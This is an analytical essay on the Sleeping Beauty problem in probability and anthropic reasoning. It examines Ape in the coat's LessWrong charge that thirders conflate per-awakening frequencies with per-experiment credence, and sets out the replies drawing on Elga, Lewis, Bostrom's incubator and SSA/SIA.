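# Ape in the coat's "Anthropical Motte and Bailey": the charge against thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and the replies

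## The Sleeping Beauty problem in its two setups

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and the philosophy of belief. A fair coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and a drug erases her memory of each waking. The puzzle is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed Heads. Philosophers call this confidence a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most people who have written on the problem answer 1/3 and are called thirders. Their main opponents, the halfers, answer 1/2. In a 2017 survey, *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, the mathematician Peter Winkler estimated that there were about a hundred articles on the problem and saw no sign of the dispute ending.

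In *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in the summer of 2023, Ape in the coat accused thirders of conflating a harmless claim with a false one. The post is the first in Ape in the coat's series on anthropic reasoning, which means reasoning from the fact that one exists or from one's place in the world. Its sequel, *Conservation of Expected Evidence and Random Sampling in Anthropics*, followed on 3 September. The phrase "motte and bailey" comes from *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005). Shackel likened certain doctrines to a medieval castle with pleasant but weakly defended land (the bailey) around a dank, secure tower on a mound (the motte). He argued that holders of such a doctrine enjoy a bold claim while nobody attacks it, retreat to a dull and safe one under criticism, and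 return to the bold one once the critic has gone.

### The classic setup and Elga's derivation

The standard form of the problem comes from Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all of this beforehand, but she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. Elga asks what her credence in Heads ought to be when she is "first awakened". He notes that the question makes sense even if the drug doesn't exist, as long as Beauty believes the researchers have one.

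Elga sets out two quick answers before arguing for his own. The case for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and Beauty always knew she would wake, so waking teaches her nothing. The case for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow Heads. In a hundred runs there would be roughly 150 wakings, 50 of them after Heads. Elga sides with 1/3, but his proof does not use the repeated runs. It starts from the three situations in which Beauty might find herself:

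- H1: the coin landed Heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed Tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed Tails and it is Tuesday.

The coin lands Heads only in H1, so her credence in H1 equals her credence in Heads. Let P be the credences she ought to have on waking, and let P(A | B) be her credence in A supposing B.

If she is told that the coin landed Tails, she knows she is in T1 or T2. The two feel the same to her and share every fact about the world, differing only in what day it is for her. Elga thinks that even a very restricted principle of indifference (the rule that one should divide credence evenly among possibilities one cannot tell apart) requires her to give them equal credence. So P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

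Suppose she hears instead that it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. Elga argues that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they have to wake her on Monday however it lands, and that her credence should not depend on when they toss it. If the toss is still to come, her credence in H1 is her credence that a fair coin will land Heads, which is 1/2. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

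All three credences are equal and they have to add up to 1. Each is 1/3, and so P(Heads) = 1/3.

P here refers to Beauty's credences on waking. Elga agrees that her credence in Heads on Sunday is 1/2, and the proof does not imply that the coin is biased. Elga's unusual explanation is that her credence falls between Sunday and Monday because the time has become relevant to whether the coin landed Heads. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3. She has received no new information, in Elga's sense of evidence that rules out some way the world might have been. The drug does not explain the change either, since nobody has given it to her by Monday morning.

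Elga accepts that this breaks Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which many philosophers find attractive. The principle says that if you are certain you will hold a given credence tomorrow, and that you will neither learn anything nor suffer any mental mishap in the meantime, you should hold that credence today. On Sunday Beauty is certain that her credence will be 1/3 on Monday, yet she rightly has a credence of 1/2. The violation looks less alarming next to an example of Winkler's that involves no drug. Fred wakes early with no clock, on a morning when a siren will sound at seven if snow has closed the school. His credence in a snow day starts at 1/2. It falls as he continues to hear nothing, because seven o'clock may already have passed, and by 6:59 it might be 1/3. Fred can know in advance that this will happen. Such failures of Reflection are ordinary for people who don't know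 what time it is.

Other thirders agree with Elga on 1/3 but disagree with him about whether waking is evidence for Tails. Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, as Winkler retells their argument, change the story so that Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. If it lands Heads, she hears "Heads and Tuesday" fifteen minutes after waking on Tuesday. Until then, she has four equally likely possibilities. If the announcement does not come, she rules out Heads and Tuesday, and the other three stay equally likely, so the probability of Heads is again 1/3. On this view, being awake is itself evidence because the original Beauty would have been asleep on Tuesday if the coin had landed Heads. This disagreement matters when a critic says what thirders as a group believe.

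### Lewis's halfer answer and Cozic's double-halfer answer

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. Mikaël Cozic compares their arguments in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, and they share most of their premises. Both give T1 and T2 equal credence and put Heads at 1/2 on Sunday. Both also have Beauty learn by conditionalisation, the usual rule, on which she discards the possibilities that her new evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. But Elga starts with her credence after she learns that it is Monday and works backwards to her credence on waking, whereas Lewis starts with her credence on waking and works forwards.

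His reason for 1/2 is that only new evidence should change a credence, and Beauty's learning that she is in H1, T1 or T2 is not evidence for either Heads or Tails. Her credence is therefore 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 each in T1 and T2. When she hears that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in Heads becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

This second figure is awkward if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because Lewis's Beauty is then twice as confident of Heads as of Tails about a coin that she knows is fair and that nobody has tossed yet. Winkler calls this "a hard position to maintain". Elga's Beauty has a more ordinary credence about the coin on Monday, but her credence in Heads dropped overnight even though, by Elga's own account, she learned nothing.

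A double halfer wants to avoid both drawbacks, and so answers 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 on learning that it is Monday. But Cozic points out that, on the premises Elga and Lewis share, learning that it is Monday must raise Beauty's credence in Heads. In both their answers it rises by exactly 1/6. A double halfer must therefore reject one of the shared premises. Cozic rejects conditionalisation and replaces it with imaging, a rule Lewis introduced in 1976 in work on conditional sentences.

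Cozic explains the difference between conditionalisation and imaging with a basket of fruit. You know that it holds an apple, a banana or both, and you give each of the three cases 1/3. Then you learn that there is no banana. Conditionalisation raises the probability of "apple alone" to 1, because it is the only case left. Imaging moves all the probability of each excluded case to the case most like it. The third from "both fruits" goes to "apple alone", which now has 2/3, and the third from "banana alone" goes to "empty basket". Imaging makes sense if you learn that somebody has just removed any banana there was, but not if you learn what was in the basket all along.

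If Beauty starts with Lewis's credences, she gives 1/2 to "Heads and Monday", 1/4 to "Tails and Monday" and 1/4 to "Tails and Tuesday". When she learns that it is Monday, imaging moves the 1/4 from "Tails and Tuesday" to "Tails and Monday", the most similar case in which it is Monday. Her credences in Heads and Tails therefore both stay at 1/2. Applying the rule backwards from Elga's credence of 1/2 in Heads after the news also gives 1/2 on waking.

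It is harder to say whether Beauty should use imaging. The rule suits news of a change, and the day has changed since Sunday. But when she hears that it is Monday, she already knows that it is Monday or Tuesday, so the announcement only narrows the possibilities, which seems to call for conditionalisation. Cozic concedes that if it does, his argument fails. He replies with a second basket example, in which a person learns in two stages what somebody has removed, and imaging seems the better rule for both stages. This gives his argument some support by analogy. Other double halfers argue differently. Joseph Halpern, for instance, distinguishes the probability of Heads given that it *is* Monday from the probability of Heads given that Beauty *learns* it is Monday.

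A more everyday case from Winkler makes the three positions easier to distinguish. Charlie has taken a new sleeping pill. In trials, half the subjects slept through the night, and the other half woke once in the dark, forgot about it, and woke again in the morning. Charlie wakes behind blackout shades and cannot tell what time it is. A thirder says his credence that the pill worked should be 1/3, rising to 1/2 if he lifts the shade and sees the sun. On Lewis's reasoning, it should start at 1/2 and rise to 2/3 if he sees the sun. A double halfer says it should stay at 1/2 even then. If he sees stars, everyone agrees that the pill has failed.

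### The incubator setup

The incubator setup comes from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about evidence that people can have only because they are there to have it. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands Tails, the machine creates two people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. (Bostrom swaps Heads and Tails, and in his first telling the occupants learn the colour of their beards instead of their room number.) Unlike Sleeping Beauty, the occupants are given no drug and did not exist before the toss. Each knows the rules but cannot at first tell which room they are in. You are one of them. What should your credence in Heads be, and what should it become when you learn that you are in Room 1?

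Bostrom uses two general assumptions to approach the question. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. It is most clearly appealing when the number of observers is known. If a dungeon has a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red, a prisoner who cannot see the outside of his cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who *might* exist, which favours hypotheses with more observers. Bostrom's own SIA includes only that preference, and he adds SSA separately. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, combines the two, as most people in the debate now do.

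SSA and SIA give the same probabilities in the dungeon but different ones in the incubator, where the coin toss determines how many people exist. Under SSA, you assign 1/2 to Heads and split the other 1/2 equally between the two rooms under Tails, so learning that you are in Room 1 raises the probability of Heads to 2/3. Under SIA, you assign 1/3 to each of the three positions you might occupy, so learning that you are in Room 1 raises the probability of Heads from 1/3 to 1/2. These are Lewis's and Elga's numbers, respectively. Armstrong accordingly treats SSA as the halfer position and SIA as the thirder position in the classic setup too, with Beauty's possible wakings taking the place of possible people.

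Bostrom also describes the double halfer's two answers in *Anthropic Bias*. He calls this the naïve model, in which Beauty's credence in Heads stays at 1/2 throughout because the coin is fair. The credences in Heads are as follows.

| Position | On waking (or on finding that you exist) | On learning "Monday" or "Room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

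Bostrom rejects the naïve model for the incubator with an argument that relies on neither SSA nor SIA. If you discovered that you were in Room 2, you would know that the coin had landed Tails, so your credence in Tails would rise to 1. For your credences to be coherent, discovering that you were in Room 1 must lower your credence in Tails, and so count in favour of Heads.

Under SSA, the effect of such a discovery depends on which beings belong to the reference class, Bostrom's term for the group from which you imagine yourself as a random pick. In his example, the machine puts a rock in Room 2 instead of a second person. You could never have been the rock, so learning that you are in Room 1 leaves your credence in Heads at 1/2.

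## The charge that thirders run two claims together

Ape in the coat accepts that 1/3 measures something, but argues that thirders give that number for two reasons, one sound and one unsound, and treat them as one. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* includes a short program to separate the two reasons. It runs the classic setup 100,000 times and records at every waking whether the coin landed Heads.

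The program keeps two lists. The per-awakening list gains an entry each time Beauty wakes, so a Heads run adds one entry and a Tails run adds two. Heads makes up 0.332 of that list. The per-experiment list keeps one entry for each run, with Tuesday's entry overwriting Monday's, and Heads makes up 0.502 of it. The author rightly finds the difference "completely unsurprising", since a fair coin would produce both results.

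### The motte and the bailey

The motte is the claim that 1/3 is the share of awakenings that follow Heads. Ape in the coat would rather keep "credence" for the share of experiments, and draws a comparison with the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch. The chance of winning by switching is 2/3 because switching wins two games out of three, not because the contestant has made two guesses. But Ape in the coat doesn't object to people counting awakenings, provided they don't claim that it helps them predict the toss. The two camps then "are just using different definitions", can translate each other's statements and will take the same bets.

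A simple bet shows this. Suppose that at each waking somebody offers Beauty a ticket that pays $3 if the coin landed Tails. A thirder values the ticket at 2/3 of $3, or $2. A person who counts by experiments gives Tails a probability of only 1/2, but knows that Beauty will buy two tickets after Tails and one after Heads. At $2 a ticket, she loses $2 after Heads and makes $1 twice after Tails, so she breaks even on average, and both camps arrive at the same price.

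The bailey is the claim that waking gives Beauty evidence that makes Tails 2/3 likely in her current experiment. Ape in the coat traces it to theories that tell people to update on their own existence, and mocks it as a belief in "psychic powers to blackmail reality". The argument against it is that Beauty wakes in every experiment, so she gets this evidence every time. If it made Tails 2/3 likely, the coin would land Tails in two experiments out of three. It lands Tails in one out of two, so a Beauty who always says "Tails" is right in half of her experiments, the same as anyone else guessing a fair coin.

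### The fifther check

The post has a neat way of showing that the two claims are different. Suppose that the coin really did land Tails two times in three, and that Beauty also counted her guesses per awakening. In 300 experiments there would be 100 wakings after Heads and 400 after Tails. The share of Heads would be

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 4/3) = 1/5.

The author ran the program again with the chance of Heads set to 0.33 and got 0.196. Anyone who holds both claims should therefore be a "fifther". A thirder can get 1/3 from either the extra waking or a bias towards Tails, but not both.

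This applies to a person who believes that Tails comes up in two-thirds of experiments and then counts the wakings as well, but not to a thirder who starts with a fair coin and adjusts once for the second waking. Ape in the coat doesn't think that many people hold both claims at once, and suggests instead that they mistake the two for a single position and move between them, often without noticing. The mistake is natural because the claims usually go together, and the Sleeping Beauty problem is one of the rare cases designed so that they don't. Ordinarily, if two-thirds of your experiences come after Tails, Tails is twice as likely as Heads, and what is true of two-thirds of a population is 2/3 likely to be true of you.

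The post doesn't quote a thirder making the move. The only thirder it discusses by name is Elga, and it disputes his proof. Elga's quick argument for 1/3, which comes before the proof in the same paper, would have been better evidence. There he goes from the share of wakings that follow Heads to a credence of 1/3 that this waking is one of them, "and hence" to a credence of 1/3 that the coin landed Heads on that trial. He adds that the reasoning still holds if the experiment happens only once. Within two sentences, he has moved from a frequency over wakings to a belief about one toss. But he makes the inference openly, so a critic can accept or reject it, and he does not fall back on the frequency when challenged. Shackel's phrase "motte and bailey" describes falling back under criticism, and the post's only evidence of that is its author's impression of how people argue.

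### Definitions, or a real dispute?

Two readers defended thirders in incompatible ways. Simon saw no confusion to clear up. He wrote that nobody believes an outsider's probability should differ from 1/2. In his view, thirders define subjective probability by "this awakening", Ape in the coat defines it by "this experiment", and the rest is "a matter of definitions". If he is right, thirders make only the easily defended claim, the motte.

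The other reader, who was running a question about the problem on the prediction site Manifold, thought that many thirders live in the bailey and say so. The evidence was a paper in which Silvia Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty* (2022), treats waking as an ordinary piece of evidence. Milano's Beauty distinguishes four states: Heads or Tails, combined with day 1 or day 2. They include Heads on day 2, when she is asleep. The coin is fair, so the two Heads states share a probability of 1/2. Let α be the probability that it is day 1, supposing Heads. Beauty is awake in both Tails states but in only one of the Heads states, and Bayes' theorem gives

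P(Heads | awake) = α / (1 + α).

Milano thinks that a person who doesn't know the day should set α at 1/2, which makes Beauty's credence in Heads 1/3. If she then learns that it is day 1, her credence returns to 1/2. Lewis's answer comes from the same formula with α = 1, on the ground that Beauty could never experience a second day after Heads. The description of the experiment doesn't fix α, so for Milano the disagreement is about prior probabilities, those held before the evidence comes in. Milano also corrects Elga. Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake on day 1, but on waking she learns only that she is awake *today*, which had a prior probability of 3/4.

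Other thirders are just as open about it. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) calls being awake "nontrivial extra information" and imagines a Prince Probability who might meet Beauty, and who lowers his credence in Heads to 1/3 if he finds her awake. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives Beauty a lucid dream on both mornings, before anyone wakes her. The rest of the argument follows Dorr and Arntzenius's, except that being woken, rather than a missing announcement, rules out "Heads and Tuesday". None of these writers retreats from the bailey to a harmless remark about counting, so Ape in the coat can't answer them by complaining about a switch and has to show that the bailey is false.

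The Manifold commenter also noticed that the bailey had two wordings. In the post at that time, it was the claim that waking lawfully leads Beauty to think "that the coin landed Tails with 2/3 probability". In the comments, it was the claim that taking part lets her guess Tails correctly in two-thirds of the experiments. The commenter agreed that the second claim was false but thought it was a different position from the first. Ape in the coat couldn't see the difference, and repeated the argument that evidence which arrives in every experiment must be right in two experiments out of three. The commenter explained that the post's looser wording could refer to a probability per awakening. Ape in the coat then offered to add "in this experiment, not just on average awakening", and the post now includes those words.

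The commenter was right that the positions differ. Beauty can be 2/3 confident of Tails at each waking, which matches the fraction of her wakings that follow Tails. She still wins only half of the experiments by saying "Tails", and she can know this in advance. Ape in the coat's inference would be valid if she received the evidence equally often after Heads and after Tails, but she receives it once after Heads and twice after Tails. A thirder can therefore hold that P(Heads) is 1/3 on waking without claiming to win two-thirds of the experiments.

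The new wording is still ambiguous, because "in this experiment" might refer to the toss that Beauty is being asked about or to the share of experiments in which she is right. Elga and Milano do claim 2/3 confidence in Tails for that one toss, but neither has to claim anything about the share. Ape in the coat can reply that a credence about a toss *ought* to match the share of tosses. But that is the point in dispute, so Ape in the coat can't assume it when charging thirders with confusion.

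### Whether Elga's result contradicts the fair coin

A similar misreading weakens the post's complaint about Elga's proof. Elga concludes that Tails has probability 2/3, and Ape in the coat takes this to be about the coin in general, because nothing in Elga's model represents waking. The conclusion would then contradict the fairness of the coin, which Elga used to reach it.

But the 2/3 is Beauty's credence on waking. Elga uses the coin's fairness only to set her credence after she learns that it is Monday. On his figures, that credence is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, as it should be for a fair coin.

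The complaint is partly fair as a criticism of presentation. Piva and Ruffolo (2024), in *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*, support the thirder answer. Yet they warn that Elga's calculation can lead a reader to conclude that P(Heads) was 1/3 all along, because the calculation does not treat waking as an event that might not have occurred. They write P(Heads) = 1/2 and P(Heads | awake) = 1/3 as separate statements, which removes the appearance of contradiction.

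A commenter on the post added that most thirders disagree with Elga here anyway, since they do regard waking as evidence, so an attack on his proof doesn't refute their position. Ape in the coat answered that they were reading an update into Elga's model that it doesn't contain. That is a fair point about Elga's text, but Milano's formula explicitly includes the update.

### Two numbers instead of one

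Some readers liked the distinction between the two counts better than the accusation built on it. One of them defended the per-experiment count by comparing Beauty to an exam candidate who chooses answer (a), is confident of it for nine minutes, and then changes to (b). An examiner marks only the final answer, however long the candidate believed the other one. The reader argued that a guess on Tuesday should likewise replace the guess on Monday. The reply was that Beauty has a still later opinion. On Wednesday she learns that the experiment is over, and everybody agrees that her credence is then 1/2. If only final answers count, the question about Monday and Tuesday has no answer.

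One proposal from the discussion was to give Beauty two numbers. "Quobability" would be the share of all guesses that are correct, and "Srobability" the share of all trials that include a correct guess. For Heads the values are 1/3 and 1/2, and on this view the word "probability" is too vague to specify either one. Which number Beauty needs depends on the stakes. If every right guess wins a dollar and every wrong one loses a dollar, she should always say "Tails". If a single wrong guess means death, always saying "Heads" and always saying "Tails" are equally good, because either plan saves her in half the trials.

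Radford Neal, who argued for 1/3 throughout the thread, would not accept the split. He takes probability to be a person's degree of belief at the time of judging, which should serve for every decision she faces at that time, so there is no denominator to choose. He applied this to the deadly game. Suppose Beauty has planned to say "Tails". If her credence in Heads on waking is 1/3, she thinks she has about a 2/3 chance of surviving if she keeps to the plan and 1/3 if she switches, so she keeps to it. If her credence is 1/2, she thinks switching gives her a 1/2 chance and the plan slightly less, because she might make a mistake at the other waking, so she abandons a plan that was as good as any. If she switches at one waking but follows the plan out of habit at the other, she dies whenever the coin landed Tails.

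In Neal's other example, Beauty must decide whether to eat a muffin from a café where, only on Tuesdays, the baker adds something that gives her a stomach ache. She will eat it if the chance that it is Tuesday is below 30%. A thirder puts that chance at 1/3 and wouldn't eat the muffin, while a halfer puts it at 1/4 and would. Neal argued that, whichever is right, her choice can't depend on which guessing game the researchers are also playing with her.

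The muffins expose a gap in the proposal. Counting by trials gives Beauty no usable chance that today is Tuesday, since every trial contains a Monday waking and half also contain a Tuesday one. But she gets a stomach ache after each waking on which she eats the wrong muffin, so the example already requires counting by wakings, and a believer in two numbers can say that the per-guess number is the one to use for muffins. The commenter who had proposed the two numbers thought the exchange had turned into the old argument about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

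### Groisman's box and the February 2024 post

Ape in the coat came to think that this solution was too easy. In *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, published on 6 February 2024, Ape in the coat admits to having had a "faint hope" that the motte and bailey post would settle the problem. Returning to the falling tree, Ape in the coat argues that "sound" is a loose everyday word, but "probability" has a precise mathematical definition, so an ambiguity in it needs explaining.

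The post credits the idea of two valid answers to Berry Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*. Groisman replaces Beauty with a machine that tosses a fair coin many times. After Heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after Tails two red ones. The chance that it puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2. The chance that a ball later drawn from the full box is green is 1/3, because each toss adds, on average, half a green ball and one red ball. Groisman argues that people go wrong by treating "a green ball goes in" and "a green ball comes out" as the same event. For Beauty, 1/2 is the answer "under the setup of coin tossing" and 1/3 the answer "under the setup of wakening". Groisman takes the researchers to be asking about the waking, and does not treat the two setups as equally good readings of their question.

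Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016) accepts Groisman's two readings but observes that they don't explain why each side is so sure that the other is wrong. Ape in the coat has likewise noticed that people agree their opponents are answering a different question, and then ask them to concede that it is the wrong one.

The February post blames the box for part of this. Groisman's label "setup of wakening" makes it seem that 1/3 must be the answer to a question put to Beauty on waking. But drawing a ball involves no toss, and the ball comes from a pile built up over many tosses, whereas a single toss determines how often Beauty wakes, and wakings in other weeks play no part. The author suggests that a more faithful machine would toss once, fill the box and draw one ball, which would be green half the time. Thirders will object that it should draw twice after Tails,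 which restarts the original dispute. Piva and Ruffolo make the same change to the box and also get 1/2, but they think it leaves out the effect of erasing Beauty's memory, and they remain thirders.

Ape in the coat argues that the box shows the central disagreement. Thirders treat "this awakening" as a random pick from three possible awakenings, and halfers treat it as a random pick from two results of a coin toss. The author considers this an objective disagreement, so at least one side must be wrong.

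Several commenters doubted it. One said that probability theory gives an answer under either assumption about sampling and that neither assumption need be the correct one. Another, who had once found the problem confusing, now thought that the answer depends on what you are trying to do, and that discovering a question is undefined is progress nobody should undo. Ape in the coat replied that mathematics preserves truth, so a model that produces paradoxes must contain a false assumption. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, which followed in March 2024, attributes the false assumption to thirders, who treat the Monday and Tuesday wakings after Tails as mutually exclusive when both happen in the same run. In 2023 the author had been content to call the count per awakening another definition of probability, but by March 2024 no longer considered it a probability.

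## Whether the two setups call for different answers

Ape in the coat's second charge is about thirders' reasons for their answer, and it could stand even if no thirder confused a share of awakenings with a prediction. In *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, Ape in the coat observes that people who answer 1/3 in the classic setup also answer 1/3 in the incubator setup, "for mostly the same reasons". But Elga's proof, the best known of those reasons, requires Beauty's credence in Heads to be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. The matching step in the incubator setup is learning that you are in Room 1, and Ape in the coat argues that the probability of Heads is then 2/3. If so, even a thirder who is right about the classic setup needs another argument for the incubator setup.

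### The incubator simulation

The evidence is another short program. It tosses a fair coin and, after Heads, puts you in Room 1. After Tails it makes a second random choice, which puts you in one room and the other person in the other. Let H1, T1 and T2 now stand for a coin result and a room instead of a coin result and a day. H1 then has probability 1/2, and T1 and T2 have 1/4 each. The author ran the program 100,000 times and kept only the runs that put you in Room 1. That leaves about 75,000 runs, some 50,000 of them Heads, and the program duly gave Heads a share of 0.669. The exact figure is

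P(Heads | Room 1) = 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The classic program has a similar filter for Monday. Every run includes a Monday waking, so the filter removes no runs, and Heads still makes up 0.4996 of them. In the incubator, by contrast, you are certain to be in Room 1 only if the coin lands Heads. This difference is why Ape in the coat is a double halfer in the classic setup and a halfer in the incubator.

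But the classic filter checks whether a Monday waking happens at some point in the run, while the incubator filter checks where a single person ended up. Swapping the filters swaps the results. Someone is in Room 1 in every run of the incubator, so a filter for "Room 1 is occupied" leaves Heads at 1/2. If the classic program picked one of the two Tails wakings at random and kept the runs in which it picked Monday, Heads would come out at 2/3. The programs can't show that the setups differ, because Ape in the coat built the difference into them. Ape in the coat still needs a reason to follow one person in the incubator and the whole run in the classic setup.

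### The incubator's motte and bailey

The first charge also has an incubator version. In the motte, Ape in the coat supposes that the people created care about each other and add up their correct guesses. If everyone says "Tails", two people are right after Tails and one is wrong after Heads, so over many runs two-thirds of the guesses are right. Ape in the coat links this scoring to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. On this reading, 2/3 describes the expected utility of an answer, not the probability of Tails. The bailey is that your existence makes it 2/3 likely that the coin landed Tails, and therefore 2/3 likely that there is somebody in the other room.

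Mutual concern matters more in the incubator than in the classic setup. There, halfers and thirders would both pay $2 for a ticket worth $3 on Tails, because after Tails the same Beauty buys two tickets with her own money. In the incubator, two people buy one ticket each after Tails. A selfish halfer will pay no more than $1.50, while a selfish thirder will pay $2. They agree on a price only if the halfer also counts the other person's winnings and expects that person to choose as she does. So the claim that the two camps can translate each other's statements and take the same bets doesn't carry over to selfish people in the incubator. Two-thirds of the people created are still created after Tails, whether or not they care about each other.

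### The missing fourth case

One commenter on the post objected that the program left out a possibility. A thirder who accepts SIA starts with four equally likely cases. In one of them, H2, the coin landed Heads and you would have been in Room 2, which is empty. Finding that you exist rules out H2. Learning that you are in Room 1 then rules out T2.

| Case | Ape in the coat: you exist | Ape in the coat: Room 1 | SIA thirder: at the start | SIA thirder: you exist | SIA thirder: Room 1 |
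|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| H2 | not included | not included | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

By the thirder's figures, Heads has probability 1/2 given Room 1, as Elga's proof requires. The commenter called the program "essentially a simulation based on SSA". Ape in the coat disagreed, replying that the program follows the experiment as stated and that SSA wrongly extends the same pattern to every other experiment.

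Bostrom's treatment of the incubator supports the commenter. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he works through the case once with SSA alone and once with SIA added. Both times, your chance of being the person in the first room is 1 if the machine made one person and 1/2 if it made two. So the two sides agree that finding yourself in Room 1 is twice as likely after Heads, which is the fact Ape in the coat cites against thirders. They disagree about the odds before that discovery. With SSA alone, the odds of Heads to Tails start at 1 to 1 and double to 2 to 1. With SIA added, they start at 1 to 2 and double to even. The program gives you exactly one place in every run, which fixes the earlier odds at 1 to 1, so it had to return about 2/3. It correctly works out a consequence of SSA but can't test SSA against SIA.

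### Simon's version of Elga's proof

Simon suggested that the classic program would model the incubator at least as well if its author replaced "Monday" with "Room 1" and "Tuesday" with "Room 2". The relabelled program records both people who exist after Tails and leaves open how to weight them. He didn't rule out preferring a halfer's assumption in one problem and a thirder's in the other, but the mathematics allows either assumption in both.

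He then rewrote Elga's proof for the incubator. If you learn that the coin landed Tails, you can't tell the two rooms apart, so P(T1) = P(T2). If you learn instead that you are in Room 1, Heads and Tails should be equally likely because the coin is fair, so P(H1) = P(T1). The three probabilities are therefore equal, and each is 1/3.

Simon conceded that the second step is "more questionable" here. Elga can appeal to a toss on Monday night, whereas a machine that creates both people at once has to toss the coin first. But Simon added that one could easily redesign the machine to fill Room 2 later, and that Elga's argument would then apply much as before. He thought it equally reasonable to believe that the timing matters or that it doesn't.

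Ape in the coat rejected the renamed program because it would erase the differences that the post is about. In Sleeping Beauty, one person lives through both Monday and Tuesday, while in the incubator two different people occupy the two rooms and nobody can toss the coin after the first person exists. Simon answered that "same person" is a label people apply, and that although physical continuity is real, anyone who thinks it affects the probability has to explain why.

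The redesigned machine is awkward for Ape in the coat. It creates the occupant of Room 1 first, tells her where she is, and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to create anyone else. By the halfer's reasoning, she should be 2/3 confident before the toss that a fair coin will land Heads. Ape in the coat rejects that same answer in the classic setup because it would let Beauty predict fair coins. If the occupant's credence should instead be 1/2, then delaying the toss has changed it from 2/3, even though the machine creates the same people in the same rooms.

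### What could have failed to happen

In the September 2023 follow-up, Ape in the coat looked for a general rule that would justify treating the cases differently, and chose conservation of expected evidence. Under this principle, your credence before you look must equal the average of your possible credences afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If one finding would make Heads less likely, some other possible finding must make it more likely. A finding you were certain to get can't change your credence.

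Ape in the coat illustrates the rule with jackets. A machine creates two people however the coin lands. After Tails both get a blue jacket, and after Heads only one of them does, chosen at random. You see that yours is blue:

P(Heads | blue) = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

You might have found no blue jacket, which would have made Heads certain. The average is (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2, as the principle requires. You can beat chance here by saying "Tails" whenever your jacket is blue. You are then right in two-thirds of the experiments in which you speak, without counting any toss twice. In the second version, you always get a blue jacket, and only the other person's clothing depends on the coin. You therefore learn nothing about the coin from your jacket, and the probability of Heads stays at 1/2.

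For Ape in the coat, existing in the incubator is like the fixed jacket, because you exist in every run, while being in Room 1 is like the random jacket. On this view, the thirder's answer is right only where somebody could have been left out. Ape in the coat gives an example in a comment on another LessWrong post, *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?*. Two people volunteer for a version of Sleeping Beauty without the amnesia drug. After Heads, the researchers put one of them to sleep and then wake that person. After Tails, they do the same to both, in separate rooms. If you are put to sleep and then wake, your credence in Heads should be 1/3.

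This is the best argument in the series for separating the cases, and it shows what an SIA thirder has to defend. The thirder's numbers also average out to 1/2, but only by including H2, a case that nobody is there to observe. But Ape in the coat doesn't require an observer either. The follow-up treats survival as evidence when some of the people created are killed at random, even if the machine creates them unconscious and they never wake. The answer then depends on whether the machine builds a body that never has an experience. If it builds two bodies and, after Heads, destroys one at random before it wakes, the survivor's credence in Heads should be 1/3, whereas it should be 1/2 if the machine never builds the second body.

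Conservation of expected evidence doesn't settle the matter even where it clearly applies. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, also a LessWrong post, describes a Beauty who goes to sleep on Sunday and, after Tails, wakes on Monday as two copies in two rooms. On Tuesday each copy sees her room number. The thirder's credence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, which breaks the principle. The halfer's credence rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on seeing "Room 1", which obeys the principle but breaks another ordinary rule. Exactly one copy would see "Room 1" on Tuesday however the coin landed, so an outsider who heard that a copy had seen it would stay at 1/2. The thirder's position is a little easier in the incubator case itself, because nobody existed on Sunday to hold the earlier credence.

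### Who "you" are

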